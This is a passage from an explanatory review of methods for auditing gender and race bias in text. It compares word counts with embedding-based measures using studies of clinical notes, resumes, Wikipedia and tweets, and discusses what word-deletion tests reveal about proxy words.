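Among notes on the condition, the rates are 58% for men and 50% for women, and among other notes they are almost equal. The diagnosis therefore accounts for nearly all of the twelvefold gap. But only six of the notes on the condition are about women, so the odds ratio of 1.4 has an interval from 0.27 to 7.2. The table can't rule out that doctors prescribe the drug much more readily to men with the condition.

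Whatever the cause of this difference, a model can still use the drug's name as a proxy for gender, because 60 of the 65 notes that name the drug are about men.

Diagnosis itself may also be unequal. Minot and colleagues cite research in which men received treatment more often than women for coronary artery disease, irritable bowel syndrome and neck pain of the same severity. If doctors are slower to diagnose women, comparing only patients who already have a diagnosis hides that inequality. An auditor should therefore report the gap both overall and within each diagnosis. The overall gap shows how much a word reveals about a patient's sex, and the gap within each diagnosis helps to show where the difference comes from. Neither can establish that patients with the same needs received the same care, because that requires information on symptoms and outcomes.

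The Knesset speeches present a similar difficulty. Words typical of women included "violence", "health" and "welfare", and words typical of men included "tax", "bank" and "road". The paper treats these mainly as differences in topic, but a topic can also be a proxy for gender.

### More than 200 million resumes

The largest study of this kind compares women and men in the same occupation. Minot and colleagues used over 200 million US resumes from the company FutureFit AI. They matched the job titles to 867 official occupations by comparing embeddings of the titles. They then counted the words in women's and men's resumes within each occupation, so that differences between occupations such as nursing and engineering would not hide other differences between women's and men's resumes.

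Their main measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two groups' word frequencies as shares of all their words, and $M$ is the average of the two, then

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P_1 \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(P_2 \,\|\, M), \qquad D(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{M(w)}$$

Like RTD, it is zero for identical texts and breaks down into a contribution from each word. To give a sense of the scale, the researchers compared whole occupations. The most similar pair, real-estate appraisers and real-estate brokers, had a divergence of 0.037, and the most different pair, dishwashers and aerospace engineers, had a divergence of 0.498.

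Word use still differed clearly between women and men in the same occupation. Female software developers more often wrote "requirements", "cases" and "tests", while male developers more often wrote "embedded" and "hardware". Female lawyers used more words from family law, such as "guardianship", and male lawyers used more from intellectual property and personal injury. These words seem to reflect specialties, so even a detailed job title doesn't control for much of the difference in subject matter. A topic model, which groups texts by their vocabulary, showed a similar pattern. Women held 26% of the computing and mathematical positions in the data, but 13% of those in a cybersecurity topic and 61% of those in a clerical one.

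None of these words names a gender, but any of them could act as a proxy for gender in a program that ranks developers or lawyers. The study did not test such a program, so its counts show only that this harm is possible.

Minot and colleagues also compared the language gap with the pay gap and found that women earned relatively more where their resumes differed more from men's, the reverse of what they had expected. After controlling for year, broad occupation, location and women's share of the workforce, a doubling of the divergence was associated with a 5.1% increase in women's pay as a share of men's. An analysis with RTD found a relationship in the same direction. The researchers suggest that women may be specialising, but say that their method cannot identify causes. Adding the language measures to the controls raised the share of variation explained only from 46.0% to 49.3%. In an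 audit, a larger difference in wording therefore does not by itself mean a larger disadvantage.

Minot and colleagues also used a vector measure. For each occupation, they ran a WEAT on the 50 words on each side that contributed most to the divergence, using the Google News embedding without debiasing. On its own, the WEAT score accounted for about 6% of the variation in relative pay, and for essentially none once the model included the language divergence and the other controls. The WEAT score accounted for about 18% of the variation in women's share of an occupation, and the divergence for less than 1%. Although these words came from the counts, their vectors mostly reflected which jobs people associate with women, while the counts reflected how women and men in the same job describe their work.

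## Comparing the two rankings: the study of clinical notes

The résumé study compared vectors with counts for whole occupations. The earlier study of intensive-care notes by Minot and colleagues compared them word by word. The researchers ranked words by their BERT vectors and by how unevenly they were used, and "husband" came 860th in the first ranking and 4th in the second. They looked for the words whose ranks differed most, then deleted unevenly used words to see whether a classifier could still work out a patient's sex. They posted the paper in 2021 and published it in *ACM Transactions on Computing for Healthcare* in 2022.

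### How the rankings work

Most of the notes come from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. It covers 46,520 patients (26,121 male and 20,399 female) and more than two million documents. The researchers kept only nursing notes, physicians' notes and discharge summaries from patients with at least three documents. They also removed numbers, because a high body weight, for example, could hint that the patient is a man. A second collection, n2c2, has only about 1,300 documents. Its records don't give the patient's sex, so the researchers added those labels themselves.

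To rank words by their vectors, the team chose nine female words (her, she, woman, female, Ms, Mrs, herself, girl and lady) and nine male words, and averaged the BERT vectors in each set. They fed every word from the notes into BERT on its own and computed the cosine between its vector and each average. They then sorted the words into two lists, one by similarity to the female average and one by similarity to the male average. They compared each word's positions in these lists using RTD, the formula also used for the frequency lists. Words that contributed more to the RTD received a higher BERT rank.

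To rank words by use, the team applied RTD to the frequency lists for women's and men's notes. In a final step, called RTD², they applied the formula again to each word's BERT rank and its rank by use. A word scores highly on RTD² if it is near the top of one ranking and far down the other. The aim is to find words that an embedding-based method might treat as nearly neutral even though doctors use them unevenly.

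### Words with very different ranks

Each ranking covers about 18,500 words, and rank 1 is the most gendered. The last two columns give a word's frequency rank in each group's notes.

| Word | BERT rank | Rank in the notes | Place in women's notes | Place in men's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flomax | 10,891 | 11 | 17,520 | 4,095 |
| hypothyroidism | 17,831 | 12 | 1,239 | 2,920 |
| f | 6,288 | 3 | 251 | 1,719 |
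| m | 244 | 2 | 2,103 | 249 |
| husband | 860 | 4 | 495 | 5,114 |
| wife | 13 | 1 | 5,545 | 245 |
| grandmother | 4 | 3,517 | 6,090 | 7,643 |
| cervical | 7 | 18,374 | 1,554 | 1,551 |

The figures come from the paper's supplementary table, with half ranks rounded down. The main text gives slightly different ranks for "m" (7th) and "grandmother" (3,571st) in the clinical notes.

"Hypothyroidism" is the clearest case of a difference that the vectors miss. A debiasing program that corrected words in order of BERT rank would correct more than 17,000 others first. "Flomax", which doctors often prescribe for prostate problems and kidney stones, is a little below the middle of the BERT ranking. "Husband" is a weaker example, because its BERT rank of 860 still puts it among the most gendered 5% of words. A vector-based method would probably flag it, so the two rankings differ only in how strongly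 gendered they show it to be.

At the other extreme, "cervical" has almost the same rank in women's and men's notes. Deleting it because of its BERT rank would remove medical information while hiding very little about the patient's sex. "Grandmother" is also far less gendered in the notes than its meaning suggests, but its use is not perfectly even, since its 3,517th place is still in the top fifth.

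The gaps are similar in the n2c2 documents, whose ranks appear in *Gauge against the machine* (Minot, 2022), a doctoral dissertation that includes a revised version of the study. "Mammogram" ranks 21st in the notes and 25,054th by BERT, and "flomax" ranks about 37th and 17,413th. But "cervical" ranks 2,483rd in these notes, so its use is less even than in MIMIC-III. "Pap" and "smear" are also among the 30 most unevenly used words, which suggests that these doctors write "cervical" more often about the cervix than about the neck. An auditor therefore can't assume that a word used evenly in one hospital's notes is used evenly in another's.

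### How reliable is the BERT ranking?

Some of the words at the top of the BERT ranking have no obvious connection with gender. In the MIMIC-III comparison, "biggest" is 3rd, "infected" is 5th and "trouble" is 12th. More seriously, the ranking clearly misses a lot about gender. In the n2c2 comparison, "female" ranks 5,150th and "male" ranks 21,798th, even though "male" is one of the nine words that define the male list.

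Part of the problem is probably the use of RTD on similarity lists, because the formula gives most weight to differences near the top. The team set its parameter $\alpha$ to 1/3 for the notes. At that value, a word that ranks 1st in similarity to the female list and 4th in similarity to the male list contributes 1.90, while a word that ranks 100th in one and 10,000th in the other contributes only 1.05. RTD therefore ranks the first word as more gendered, even though it is extremely similar to both lists, which is hardly a sign of gender.

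The formula has the opposite effect on medical terms. Most of them are far from all the gendered words, so they appear low in both lists. A term that is 10,000th in one list and 15,000th in the other contributes just 0.08. Such a term is very unlikely to get a high BERT rank, whatever its vector encodes about gender. The low ranks of "flomax" and "hypothyroidism" may therefore partly reflect their distance from everyday language.

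This makes the exact size of the gaps weaker evidence, but it doesn't affect the finding that doctors use these words unevenly, which comes from counting them. A simpler check would be to rank words by the difference between their two cosines. Minot and colleagues plot these differences, but they use RTD for the comparison with the notes.

If BERT's general training text caused the gaps, Clinical BERT should narrow them, since its developers trained it on notes from MIMIC-III itself. The supplementary material repeats the comparison with that model:

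| Word | BERT rank | Clinical BERT rank | Rank in the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| hypothyroidism | 17,831 | 17,820 | 12 |
| osteoporosis | 18,010 | 18,276 | 13 |
| flomax | 10,891 | 14,782 | 11 |
| ovarian | 16,374 | 13,390 | 8 |
| husband | 860 | 2,958 | 4 |
| wife | 13 | 3,588 | 1 |

Training on clinical text did not close the gaps between the two rankings. "Hypothyroidism" moved by only 11 places, and "flomax", "husband" and "wife" moved further from their ranks in the notes. But we can't conclude that the training text is unimportant, because the measure seems to work even less well in Clinical BERT. The four most gendered words in that model, by this measure, are "is", "yells", "looking" and "kids", in that order.

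### What happens to debiased vectors?

The study compared the notes with BERT and Clinical BERT as their developers released them, so the results show how poorly an ordinary model's gender lean can match the use of a word. It did not test a debiased embedding, so the effect of debiasing on the ranks can only be inferred. Subtracting a gender direction hardly changes a word's vector if the vector has little gender lean, so it is reasonable to expect the gap for "flomax" to remain after debiasing. But the paper's claim that its method offers "stronger debiasing of the data at hand" needs a direct comparison, which the paper does not provide.

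The BERT ranks also come from words in isolation. In a full note, next to the patient's symptoms and pronouns, the vector for "flomax" might lean much more towards men.

Another study, *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias*, tested a method that removes gender information from word embeddings. The debiased embeddings did worse on clinical prediction tasks than an ordinary medical version of BERT trained on abstracts of clinical trials. The researchers conclude that removing gender is a poor strategy in medicine, because a patient's sex is clinically useful. This finding concerns accuracy and leaves open whether the debiased vectors would still miss words like "flomax".

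### Uneven use and unequal illness

Many of the gaps reflect who has which disease. Women are 44% of the patients in MIMIC-III, but Minot reports that they account for 67% of recorded diagnoses of acquired hypothyroidism and 84% of those of osteoporosis. All 1,490 recorded cases of one common type of benign prostate enlargement are in men. Doctors who treated women and men with the same disease identically would still write "hypothyroidism" more often about women and "flomax" more often about men.

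The differences in family words are not evidence of worse care, because they have other explanations. "Husband" and "wife" often appear because a spouse gave the doctors information or because the note describes the patient's home life. "Daughter" is more common in women's notes, apparently because daughters speak for their mothers more often than for their fathers.

Other differences are harder to explain by illness, such as Markowitz's finding that physicians wrote more about women's emotions. Separating the two kinds of difference requires counting words within groups of similar patients. *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang et al., 2022) did this for race, partly with nursing notes from the same database. "Husband" was more common in the notes of White patients than of Black patients, and more of the White women were married. Among married women, the word still appeared in the notes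 of 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients, so marriage rates explain only part of the difference.

The setting also limits how far the results apply. Minot points out that intensive-care notes may record fewer conversations with patients, and less about their lives, than primary-care notes. Words about family and emotion could be used more or less unevenly in primary care.

### Deleting twenty obvious words

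A program may use the words at the top of the ranking to infer a patient's sex, even if the words themselves are harmless. To measure how much information these words carry, Minot and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the patient's sex from a note, then deleted words and tried again. The dissertation calls the result "potential bias", meaning a system's ability to tell the groups apart, and does not claim that it causes harm.

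The team scored the classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let $TP$ be the number of women's notes that the classifier labels correctly, $TN$ the number of men's notes it labels correctly, $FP$ the number of men's notes it labels as women's, and $FN$ the number of women's notes it labels as men's. Then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

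The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 if every label is right, −1 if every label is wrong, and about 0 for guessing. It is more informative than accuracy when one group is larger. If 56% of the notes are about men, a classifier that always answers "man" is right 56% of the time, but its MCC is 0 by convention. When the groups are the same size and errors are equally common in both, MCC is twice the accuracy minus 1, so an MCC of 0.94 means that 97% of the labels are right, and an MCC of 0.2 means that 60% are.

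In the n2c2 documents, the team deleted 20 words chosen by hand, including the common pronouns:

| Notes and training | BERT | Clinical BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original notes, one round | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 20 words deleted, one round | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| 20 words deleted, ten rounds | 0.88 | 0.56 |

After one round of training, meaning one pass through the training notes, the deletion appeared completely successful. But after ten rounds, BERT had recovered nearly all of its original performance and Clinical BERT more than half. The pronouns were evidently the easiest clues to learn, and the models found others with more training. The test doesn't show which clues these were, but the most unevenly used words left in the notes include "breast", "prostate", "pap" and "husband".

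An auditor who stopped after one round would have approved notes from which a model could still predict sex with roughly 94% accuracy. Similarly, a strong probe can recover gender from debiased vectors even when a weak one detects nothing. The collection of notes is small, so the exact scores might differ in another sample.

### Deleting words by their uneven use

For MIMIC-III, the team used a program to choose which words to delete. It sorts all the words by their contribution to the RTD between women's and men's notes, then deletes from the top until the deleted words account for a chosen share of the total RTD. The contributions are very unequal, so the first 10% takes only 268 words, and each further step takes many more.

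Before any deletion, both models predicted sex with an MCC above 0.9. Deleting the 268 words reduced the MCC to about 0.2. Deleting more made little difference until the deleted words accounted for nearly 80% of the total, when the MCC fell to about zero. By then the program had removed a large part of the notes' text.

The large fall from 0.9 to 0.2 shows that a fairly short list of words carries most of the information this classifier used. But 0.2 may understate how much information remains. The n2c2 test showed how much a model can recover with longer training. The team also chose the words using all the notes, including those later used for testing, so the list is fitted to the test notes. At a new hospital, the same 268 words might carry less of this information.

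The classifier also processed at most 512 tokens at a time. Suppose it classifies 60% of notes correctly, as an MCC of 0.2 implies for groups of equal size. If a patient has 25 notes and the errors are independent, a majority vote over the notes would be right about 85% of the time. Real errors are not independent, since doctors copy text and a patient's notes concern the same illness, so the gain would be smaller. But a system that uses a patient's whole record could still predict sex considerably more accurately than the classifier did from single notes.

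### The effect on diagnosis

Deleting words is useful only if the notes still serve their purpose. The team trained Clinical BERT to recognise each of the ten most common diagnoses in the data. With the original notes, the MCC ranged from 0.23 for urinary tract infection to 0.67 for coronary atherosclerosis (narrowed coronary arteries).

Deleting the first 268 words had almost no effect. For atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, the score for male patients was about 0.48 before and after. For six of the ten conditions, scores did not decline notably until the deleted words accounted for around 80% of the total RTD. The researchers also tried a simpler classifier on 123 conditions, with half of the total RTD deleted. Scores for most conditions were relatively unaffected, and the losses had little relation to the share of patients who were women.

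These results make the 10% level look worthwhile, since it removes most of the gender signal and barely reduces classification performance. Heavier deletion is less attractive. At 70% of the total RTD, most conditions lost between 5% and 40% of their original MCC, and a 40% loss would matter in any real system. The original scores were also modest. The researchers did not try to build the best possible classifier, and a better one might depend on details that deletion removes.

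Urinary tract infection was the exception, because its classifier lost all its predictive power under heavy deletion. Its score was the weakest before deletion, so it had the least predictive power to lose. But women account for 61% of the recorded cases, and the researchers suggest that anatomical differences in how the infection presents may be involved. If so, some of the words that identify the infection also identify the patient's sex, and deleting them removes both kinds of information.

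### Later removal tests

Adam and colleagues later asked the same question about race. They removed words such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian" from nursing notes on 28,032 patients in MIMIC-III, then trained models to predict whether a patient was Black or White. The best model had a 0.83 chance of giving a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for being Black than a randomly chosen White patient, where guessing would give 0.5. The figure was 0.78 at a second hospital, in New York, so the result isn't specific to one hospital.

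Some of the models' most predictive words reflect known differences in illness, such as "sickle" (from sickle cell anaemia) for Black patients. More worryingly, "reddened", "pale" and "bruising" predicted that a patient was White, although nurses should record these signs for everyone. The researchers suggest that nurses may be missing the signs on darker skin.

They then deleted the 25 most predictive words for each race from the MIMIC-III notes. The score fell from 0.83 to 0.73, so much of the information remained. Deleting 268 words had a stronger effect on the prediction of sex, but the two experiments differ in more than the number of words deleted. The race model read all of a patient's notes together, so many weak clues could add up, and the two scores are on different scales.

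Physicians could not reliably identify a patient's race from the notes, although the models could. Adam and colleagues showed ten of the notes to each of 42 physicians, who guessed correctly 54% of the time. A hospital therefore can't rely on doctors reading a sample of edited notes to confirm that the notes no longer reveal a patient's group.

Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*. They trained a language model to reproduce the urgency scores that emergency department staff at a Bordeaux hospital had given patients, then changed only the sex in each record. The female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get a less urgent score. When they retrained the model on records without sex markers, the gap disappeared, so proxies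 for sex did not restore it in this task.

The gap was small to begin with, and changing only the sex markers can't reveal the effect of a proxy such as "flomax", which stays in both versions of the record and so affects both scores. The result therefore fits the finding that explicit words carry most of the gender signal, but it doesn't show that the remaining words are harmless in other systems.

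Minot and colleagues suggested that future work should replace gendered words instead of deleting them, to keep sentences readable. *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias* (2025) did this with children's mental health notes used to detect anxiety. It replaced gendered words with neutral ones and filtered out less relevant sentences, because notes on girls and boys differed in information density. Substitution works for "she" and "husband", which can become "they" and "spouse", but "Flomax" has no neutral version because the drug's generic name would reveal just as much about the patient's gender.

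## When vectors and counts disagree, which to believe

"Hypothyroidism" was the 12th most unevenly used word in the intensive-care notes but ranked 17,831st by its BERT vector. That gap doesn't show which kind of measure to trust, because the vectors came from other text and the ranking method was also flawed. Studies that apply both kinds of measure to the same text are more informative, and neither kind does better in every one.

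If an auditor wants to know how often a word occurs in text about women, they should believe the count, which measures this directly, unless it rests on a handful of occurrences or on unreliable labels. A vector score can only estimate that frequency. Vectors are more useful when counts are sparse, when the auditor cares about indirect links between words, or when the question is what a model has learned.

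### What training does to a word's lean

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained word2vec on Wikipedia and then worked out how gendered each word would be if the vectors reproduced the co-occurrence counts exactly, as their debiasing theorem assumes. For a male word $x$ and a female word $y$, the two values are

$$\text{embedding: } \frac{w \cdot (x - y)}{\|x - y\|} \qquad\qquad \text{text: } k_{xy} \log \frac{p(w \mid x)}{p(w \mid y)}$$

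The logarithm is the difference between the word's PMI with $x$ and its PMI with $y$. The factor $k_{xy}$ depends only on the gendered pair and puts the text value on the same scale as the embedding value. Ethayarajh and colleagues averaged both over the ten pairs from the 2016 paper. Negative values mean a female lean, and the group averages ignore the sign. (The paper's prose swaps the symbols for the two quantities, but the column labels in its table are clear.)

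| Word or group | In the text | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words expected to be neutral | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| 68 stereotyped words | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 164 words gendered by meaning | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| hormonal | −0.326 | −0.551 |
| ballpark | 0.254 | 0.050 |

Training made almost no difference to the neutral words on average, but it amplified the stereotyped words by more than three-quarters. A poor estimate of $k_{xy}$ is unlikely to explain this, since it would have changed the text values of all three groups in the same way. The amplification may still be somewhat overstated, because the 68 words came from analogies that the 2016 team generated with an embedding, and words with a weak vector lean were less likely to appear in them.

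The averages also hide large differences between the text and the embedding for individual words. "Ballpark" leans male in the text more strongly than "nurse" leans female, but in the embedding "nurse" is about twenty times as gendered as "ballpark". An audit of the vectors alone would therefore probably miss "ballpark". "Architect" leans toward one gender in the text and the other in the embedding.

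"Doctor" and "architect" can lean female in the text because the formula measures how likely a word is to appear near each mention of a gendered term, and male terms are much more common. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, counted 11.8 million uses of "he" and 3.5 million of "she" in a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. A word could therefore occur three times as often near "he" as near "she" and still lean slightly female by this formula. So two counts of the same text can disagree, and an auditor should check whether each one adjusts for the frequency of the gendered words.

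Some of the disagreement between vectors and counts is noise in the vectors. The error in a learned association averages zero and shrinks as two words occur together more often, so words that rarely occur together can end up too close or too far apart. The vectors don't record how many co-occurrences an association is based on. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that an embedding alone can't establish whether an association is statistically significant. Significance can be tested with counts, and *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* shows how to compute confidence intervals from them.

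A model may also amplify bias in its vectors without amplifying it in the text it writes. In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2024) studied GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They found that its internal vectors were more gender-biased than its training text, but a sample of 250,000 generated texts was slightly less biased than the training text. They measured the texts by co-occurrence and the vectors with a trained probe, so part of the difference may come from the different methods.

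### Which measure tracks the job market?

Researchers often judge bias measures by how well they match women's share of each occupation. The fullest comparison is the final version of the Wikipedia study by Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2021), *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence*. It used two sets of United States job statistics, one covering 40 occupations and the other, from the census, covering 96. The table gives rank correlations with women's real share:

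| Measure | 40 occupations | 96 occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec, cosine | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Word2vec, co-occurrence | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GloVe, cosine | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| GloVe, co-occurrence | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Positive PMI, cosine | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Positive PMI, co-occurrence | 0.59 | 0.64 |

Positive PMI, which is PMI with negative values set to zero, is computed directly from counts. The co-occurrence measures for word2vec and GloVe are instead estimated from the dot products of word vectors and context vectors. Rekabsaz and colleagues averaged these estimates over 28 female terms and subtracted the average over 28 male terms. The most successful measure in the table is therefore a vector-based estimate of direct co-occurrence.

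Direct association did better in five of the six comparisons, the exception being GloVe with the 40 occupations. Simple counting also did well. With the 96 occupations, positive PMI had a higher rank correlation than any cosine measure on word2vec or GloVe vectors, although the best word2vec cosine measure had a slightly higher Pearson correlation (0.65 against 0.64).

These differences are small given the number of occupations. A correlation of 0.67 across 96 occupations has a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.77, which includes the 0.59 for cosine. Both measures score the same occupations, so a paired comparison would be more precise than this interval suggests, but the gap of 0.04 in the GloVe exception is too small to mean much. Changing the list of occupations had a larger effect than most changes of measure. It lowered GloVe's cosine score from 0.60 to 0.39, from above word2vec's cosine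 score to well below it.

### How "midwife" gets into the score for "nurse"

"Nurse" and "she" have similar vectors partly because both words occur near "midwife". An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Each number is the strength of a word's association with one context word:

| | "woman" | "man" | "midwife" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| she | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| he | 1 | 2 | 0 |

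"Nurse" is equally associated with "woman" and "man", so a direct measure based on those two words gives zero. But its cosine is 0.83 with "she" and only 0.55 with "he". Without the "midwife" column, both cosines are 0.95, so the lean toward "she" comes entirely from "midwife", a word whose dictionary definition doesn't specify a gender.

The same thing happens in real text. In Wikipedia, the five context words that contributed most to the female side of the score for "nurse" were "midwife", "nurse", "matron", "nursing" and "Filipina". For "captain", two of the top five were "commanded" and "enlisted". These links are real features of the text, but they mix gender with medicine and military service. An auditor who wants to know whether writers directly connect nursing with women should leave such words out.

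Indirect links do not always exaggerate a word's lean. Rekabsaz and colleagues found a stronger female lean for "nurse" with direct co-occurrence than with cosine, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the embedding amplified that lean fivefold. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Rekabsaz and colleagues rescaled each measure by its own range over the vocabulary and so compared relative positions, not amounts. They also computed co-occurrence from trained vectors, which may already contain some of the amplification that Ethayarajh and colleagues observed. Only a comparison with the original counts, on a common scale, can show whether training amplified a word's lean.

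Another test uses a corpus for which the correct result is known. Rekabsaz and colleagues swapped the gendered words in every Wikipedia sentence, so that "she" became "he" and vice versa, added the new sentences to the original text, and retrained the vectors. Both measures fell, as they should, and the co-occurrence measure fell further. In the earlier version of the paper, adding half of the swapped sentences changed the occupations' scores by an average of 0.044 for co-occurrence and 0.037 for cosine.

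Rekabsaz and colleagues count this greater sensitivity as an advantage, but it may come from the scale, since the average score over the whole vocabulary was also larger for co-occurrence (0.051 against 0.036). Swapping also gives "he" all the contexts of "she", including "midwife". This removes direct and indirect associations together, so the test can't show which measure separates them better.

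### Should text match job statistics?

"Librarian" is a real example of a word whose use in a text doesn't match the job market. Most people in the United States think of it as a woman's job, but Bommasani and Liang found that the word leaned male in English Wikipedia. They attribute this to Wikipedia mostly discussing holders of senior posts, such as the Librarian of Congress, most of whom have been men. Wikipedia also contains more male words than female ones, which may add to the effect because their measure counts passages without adjusting for how common each group's words are. Whatever the cause, a measure that showed a female lean here would be closer to the labour statistics but would describe Wikipedia less accurately.

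Bommasani and Liang argue that a bias score has no meaning without a stated reference. They convert a word's associations with the groups into shares $p_i$, choose reference shares $q_i$, and add up the differences:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Suppose that 80% of a model's associations for "nurse" are with women and 20% are with men, and that bias is measured by adding the differences from a baseline for each group. Compared with equal shares, the bias is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Compared with a workforce that is 90% female, it is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Compared with training text that also had 80%, it is zero. Two audits that agree on all the facts can therefore report very different amounts of bias if they use different baselines.

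Readers' judgements are a better standard for a text measure than employment figures. Bommasani and Liang asked people to read Wikipedia passages about eight occupations and judge which gender each passage associated with the job. The automatic counts correlated strongly with these judgements. Five researchers who labelled the same 40 passages also agreed well with each other (kappa = 0.79). A hospital could do the same with a few hundred of its own sentences, which would cost much less than training a new embedding.

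### Common words can look male by accident

Valentini and colleagues found that dividing by the length of the vectors doesn't fully remove the effect of word frequency from cosine similarity. In a widely used set of GloVe vectors, roughly the 3,000 most common words leaned male on average and rarer words leaned female. In the Google News word2vec vectors, the clearest shift was a male lean among the 100 most common words. The researchers found similar patterns when they trained GloVe and word2vec on Wikipedia themselves.

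To test whether common words really have more to do with men, Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words in Wikipedia, which kept the word frequencies but destroyed the contexts. They trained new vectors on each of five shuffled versions and averaged the scores. No word in a shuffled text has any real association with gender, but the cosine measures still gave common words a male lean, which was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences. With GloVe, rare words again leaned female.

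Valentini and colleagues suggest that the cause is that male words are more frequent. Vectors encode some information about word frequency, so a common word ends up slightly nearer to "he" than to "she". Their PMI measure did not clearly depend on frequency in the shuffled text, but it had a slight male skew at all frequencies and was noisy for rare words.

If a common word leans slightly male in the embedding because of its frequency, hard debiasing will remove that lean and improve the bias score, even though the text never associated the word with men. Frequency can't explain every lean, though. It shifts common words toward male, so a common word that leans female, such as "nurse", does so despite that shift.

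### Rare names and false signs of prejudice

Frequency can also distort comparisons between places. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions* (2022), van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues examined 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They trained a word2vec model on a sample from all the areas, then made a copy for each area and trained it further on 500,000 of that area's tweets. On each copy, they ran a WEAT that compared typically Black and typically White names with pleasant and unpleasant words. They repeated the process five times and averaged the results.

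The WEAT scores had statistically significant correlations with all five measures of racial attitudes or segregation in the study. The researchers then controlled for how often Black names appeared in an area's tweets as a share of all the names in the test. None of the associations remained significant:

| Measure in each area | No controls | Controlling for name frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (reaction times) | 0.23 | 0.06 |
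| Explicit bias (stated warmth) | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 |

Van Loon and colleagues attribute this to word frequency. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other, so rare names end up nearer to unpleasant words. Black names are rare in tweets from areas where few Black people live, so those areas get a high score for anti-Black bias regardless of what people there write about Black people.

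In the first column, areas with more racial resentment had less bias according to WEAT, which is a warning sign. All five associations remained significant with standard controls for poverty, education, population and region, so those controls did not reveal the problem. The case against WEAT is strongest for implicit bias, where the association fell by about three-quarters after controlling for name frequency. It is weaker for segregation, where the coefficient was also −0.12 with the standard controls, and significant. Controlling for name frequency therefore reduced the precision of that estimate more than its size.

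How often people mention a group is still worth knowing. Van Loon and colleagues recommend measuring name frequency directly and controlling for it. An auditor can then report that a group is rarely mentioned without also reporting hostility that the text may not contain.

### Where vectors have the advantage

Vectors can fill the gaps that make PMI unreliable for sparse data, and results from Wikipedia suggest that this helps. GloVe is trained on a table of log co-occurrence counts. Direct association computed from that table had a rank correlation of 0.38 with women's share of the 40 occupations. When Rekabsaz and colleagues estimated the same association from the trained GloVe vectors, the correlation rose to 0.56. With the 96 occupations the gain was negligible, from 0.40 to 0.42. Word2vec's co-occurrence estimates also did better than every count-based version of PMI on both lists. An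 auditor can therefore use vectors to fill gaps in the counts without using cosine similarity, if the context vectors are available.

Sometimes the auditor wants to find the indirect link. Rekabsaz and colleagues give the example of girls, boys and the colour pink. Writers may seldom put "girl" next to "pink", so a direct count would miss the connection, but both words occur near words for clothes. The researchers add that cosine similarity isn't ideal even here, because it also includes irrelevant links, and they leave the design of a better measure as an open question.

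Vectors can also track differences between societies. In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019) trained a separate word2vec model on English tweets from 2018 for each of 99 countries, each US state and Washington, D.C. In each model, they measured the gender lean of themed sets of words by projecting them onto the difference between female and male terms. In countries where words about government leaned more female, women had more political power relative to men, and the lean accounted for 28% of the variation in an index of political empowerment. Within the United States, women earned relatively less where words such as "dangerous" and "toxic" leaned more female, and the lean accounted for 51% of the variation in the pay gap. Random sets of words never accounted for more than 9%.

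This is good evidence that the vectors contain information about society, even with as few as 98,000 tweets from one country. But the exact percentages are probably too high, because the program used a fifth of the places to choose the best words in each set, then tested them on all the places, including that fifth. When it used every place to choose the words, the figure for the pay gap rose from 51% to 61%. Friedman and colleagues compared embeddings only with one another, so their study doesn't show that vectors are better than counts. The study would also be worth repeating with a control for the frequency of male and female words, given what happened to the racial measures.

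Their results also depended on the embedding algorithm. For the pay gap, the figure was 61% with word2vec but 30% with GloVe on the same tweets. The scoring formula matters too. Bommasani and Liang found that measures based on a principal component, like the 2016 gender direction, often failed to track employment over time or across occupations, while measures that average the gendered words tracked it reliably.

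They also scored eight debiased embeddings with their own measure, and bias rose in seven, although each debiasing method had reduced bias on the measure it was designed for. Part of this rise could come from their formula, which divides the difference between two cosines by their sum. If debiasing reduced a word's cosines with female and male terms from 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.06 and 0.03, the difference would shrink from 0.10 to 0.03, but the ratio would rise from 0.20 to 0.33. An auditor should look at the cosines themselves before concluding that debiasing made a word more biased.

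### Evidence from current embedding models

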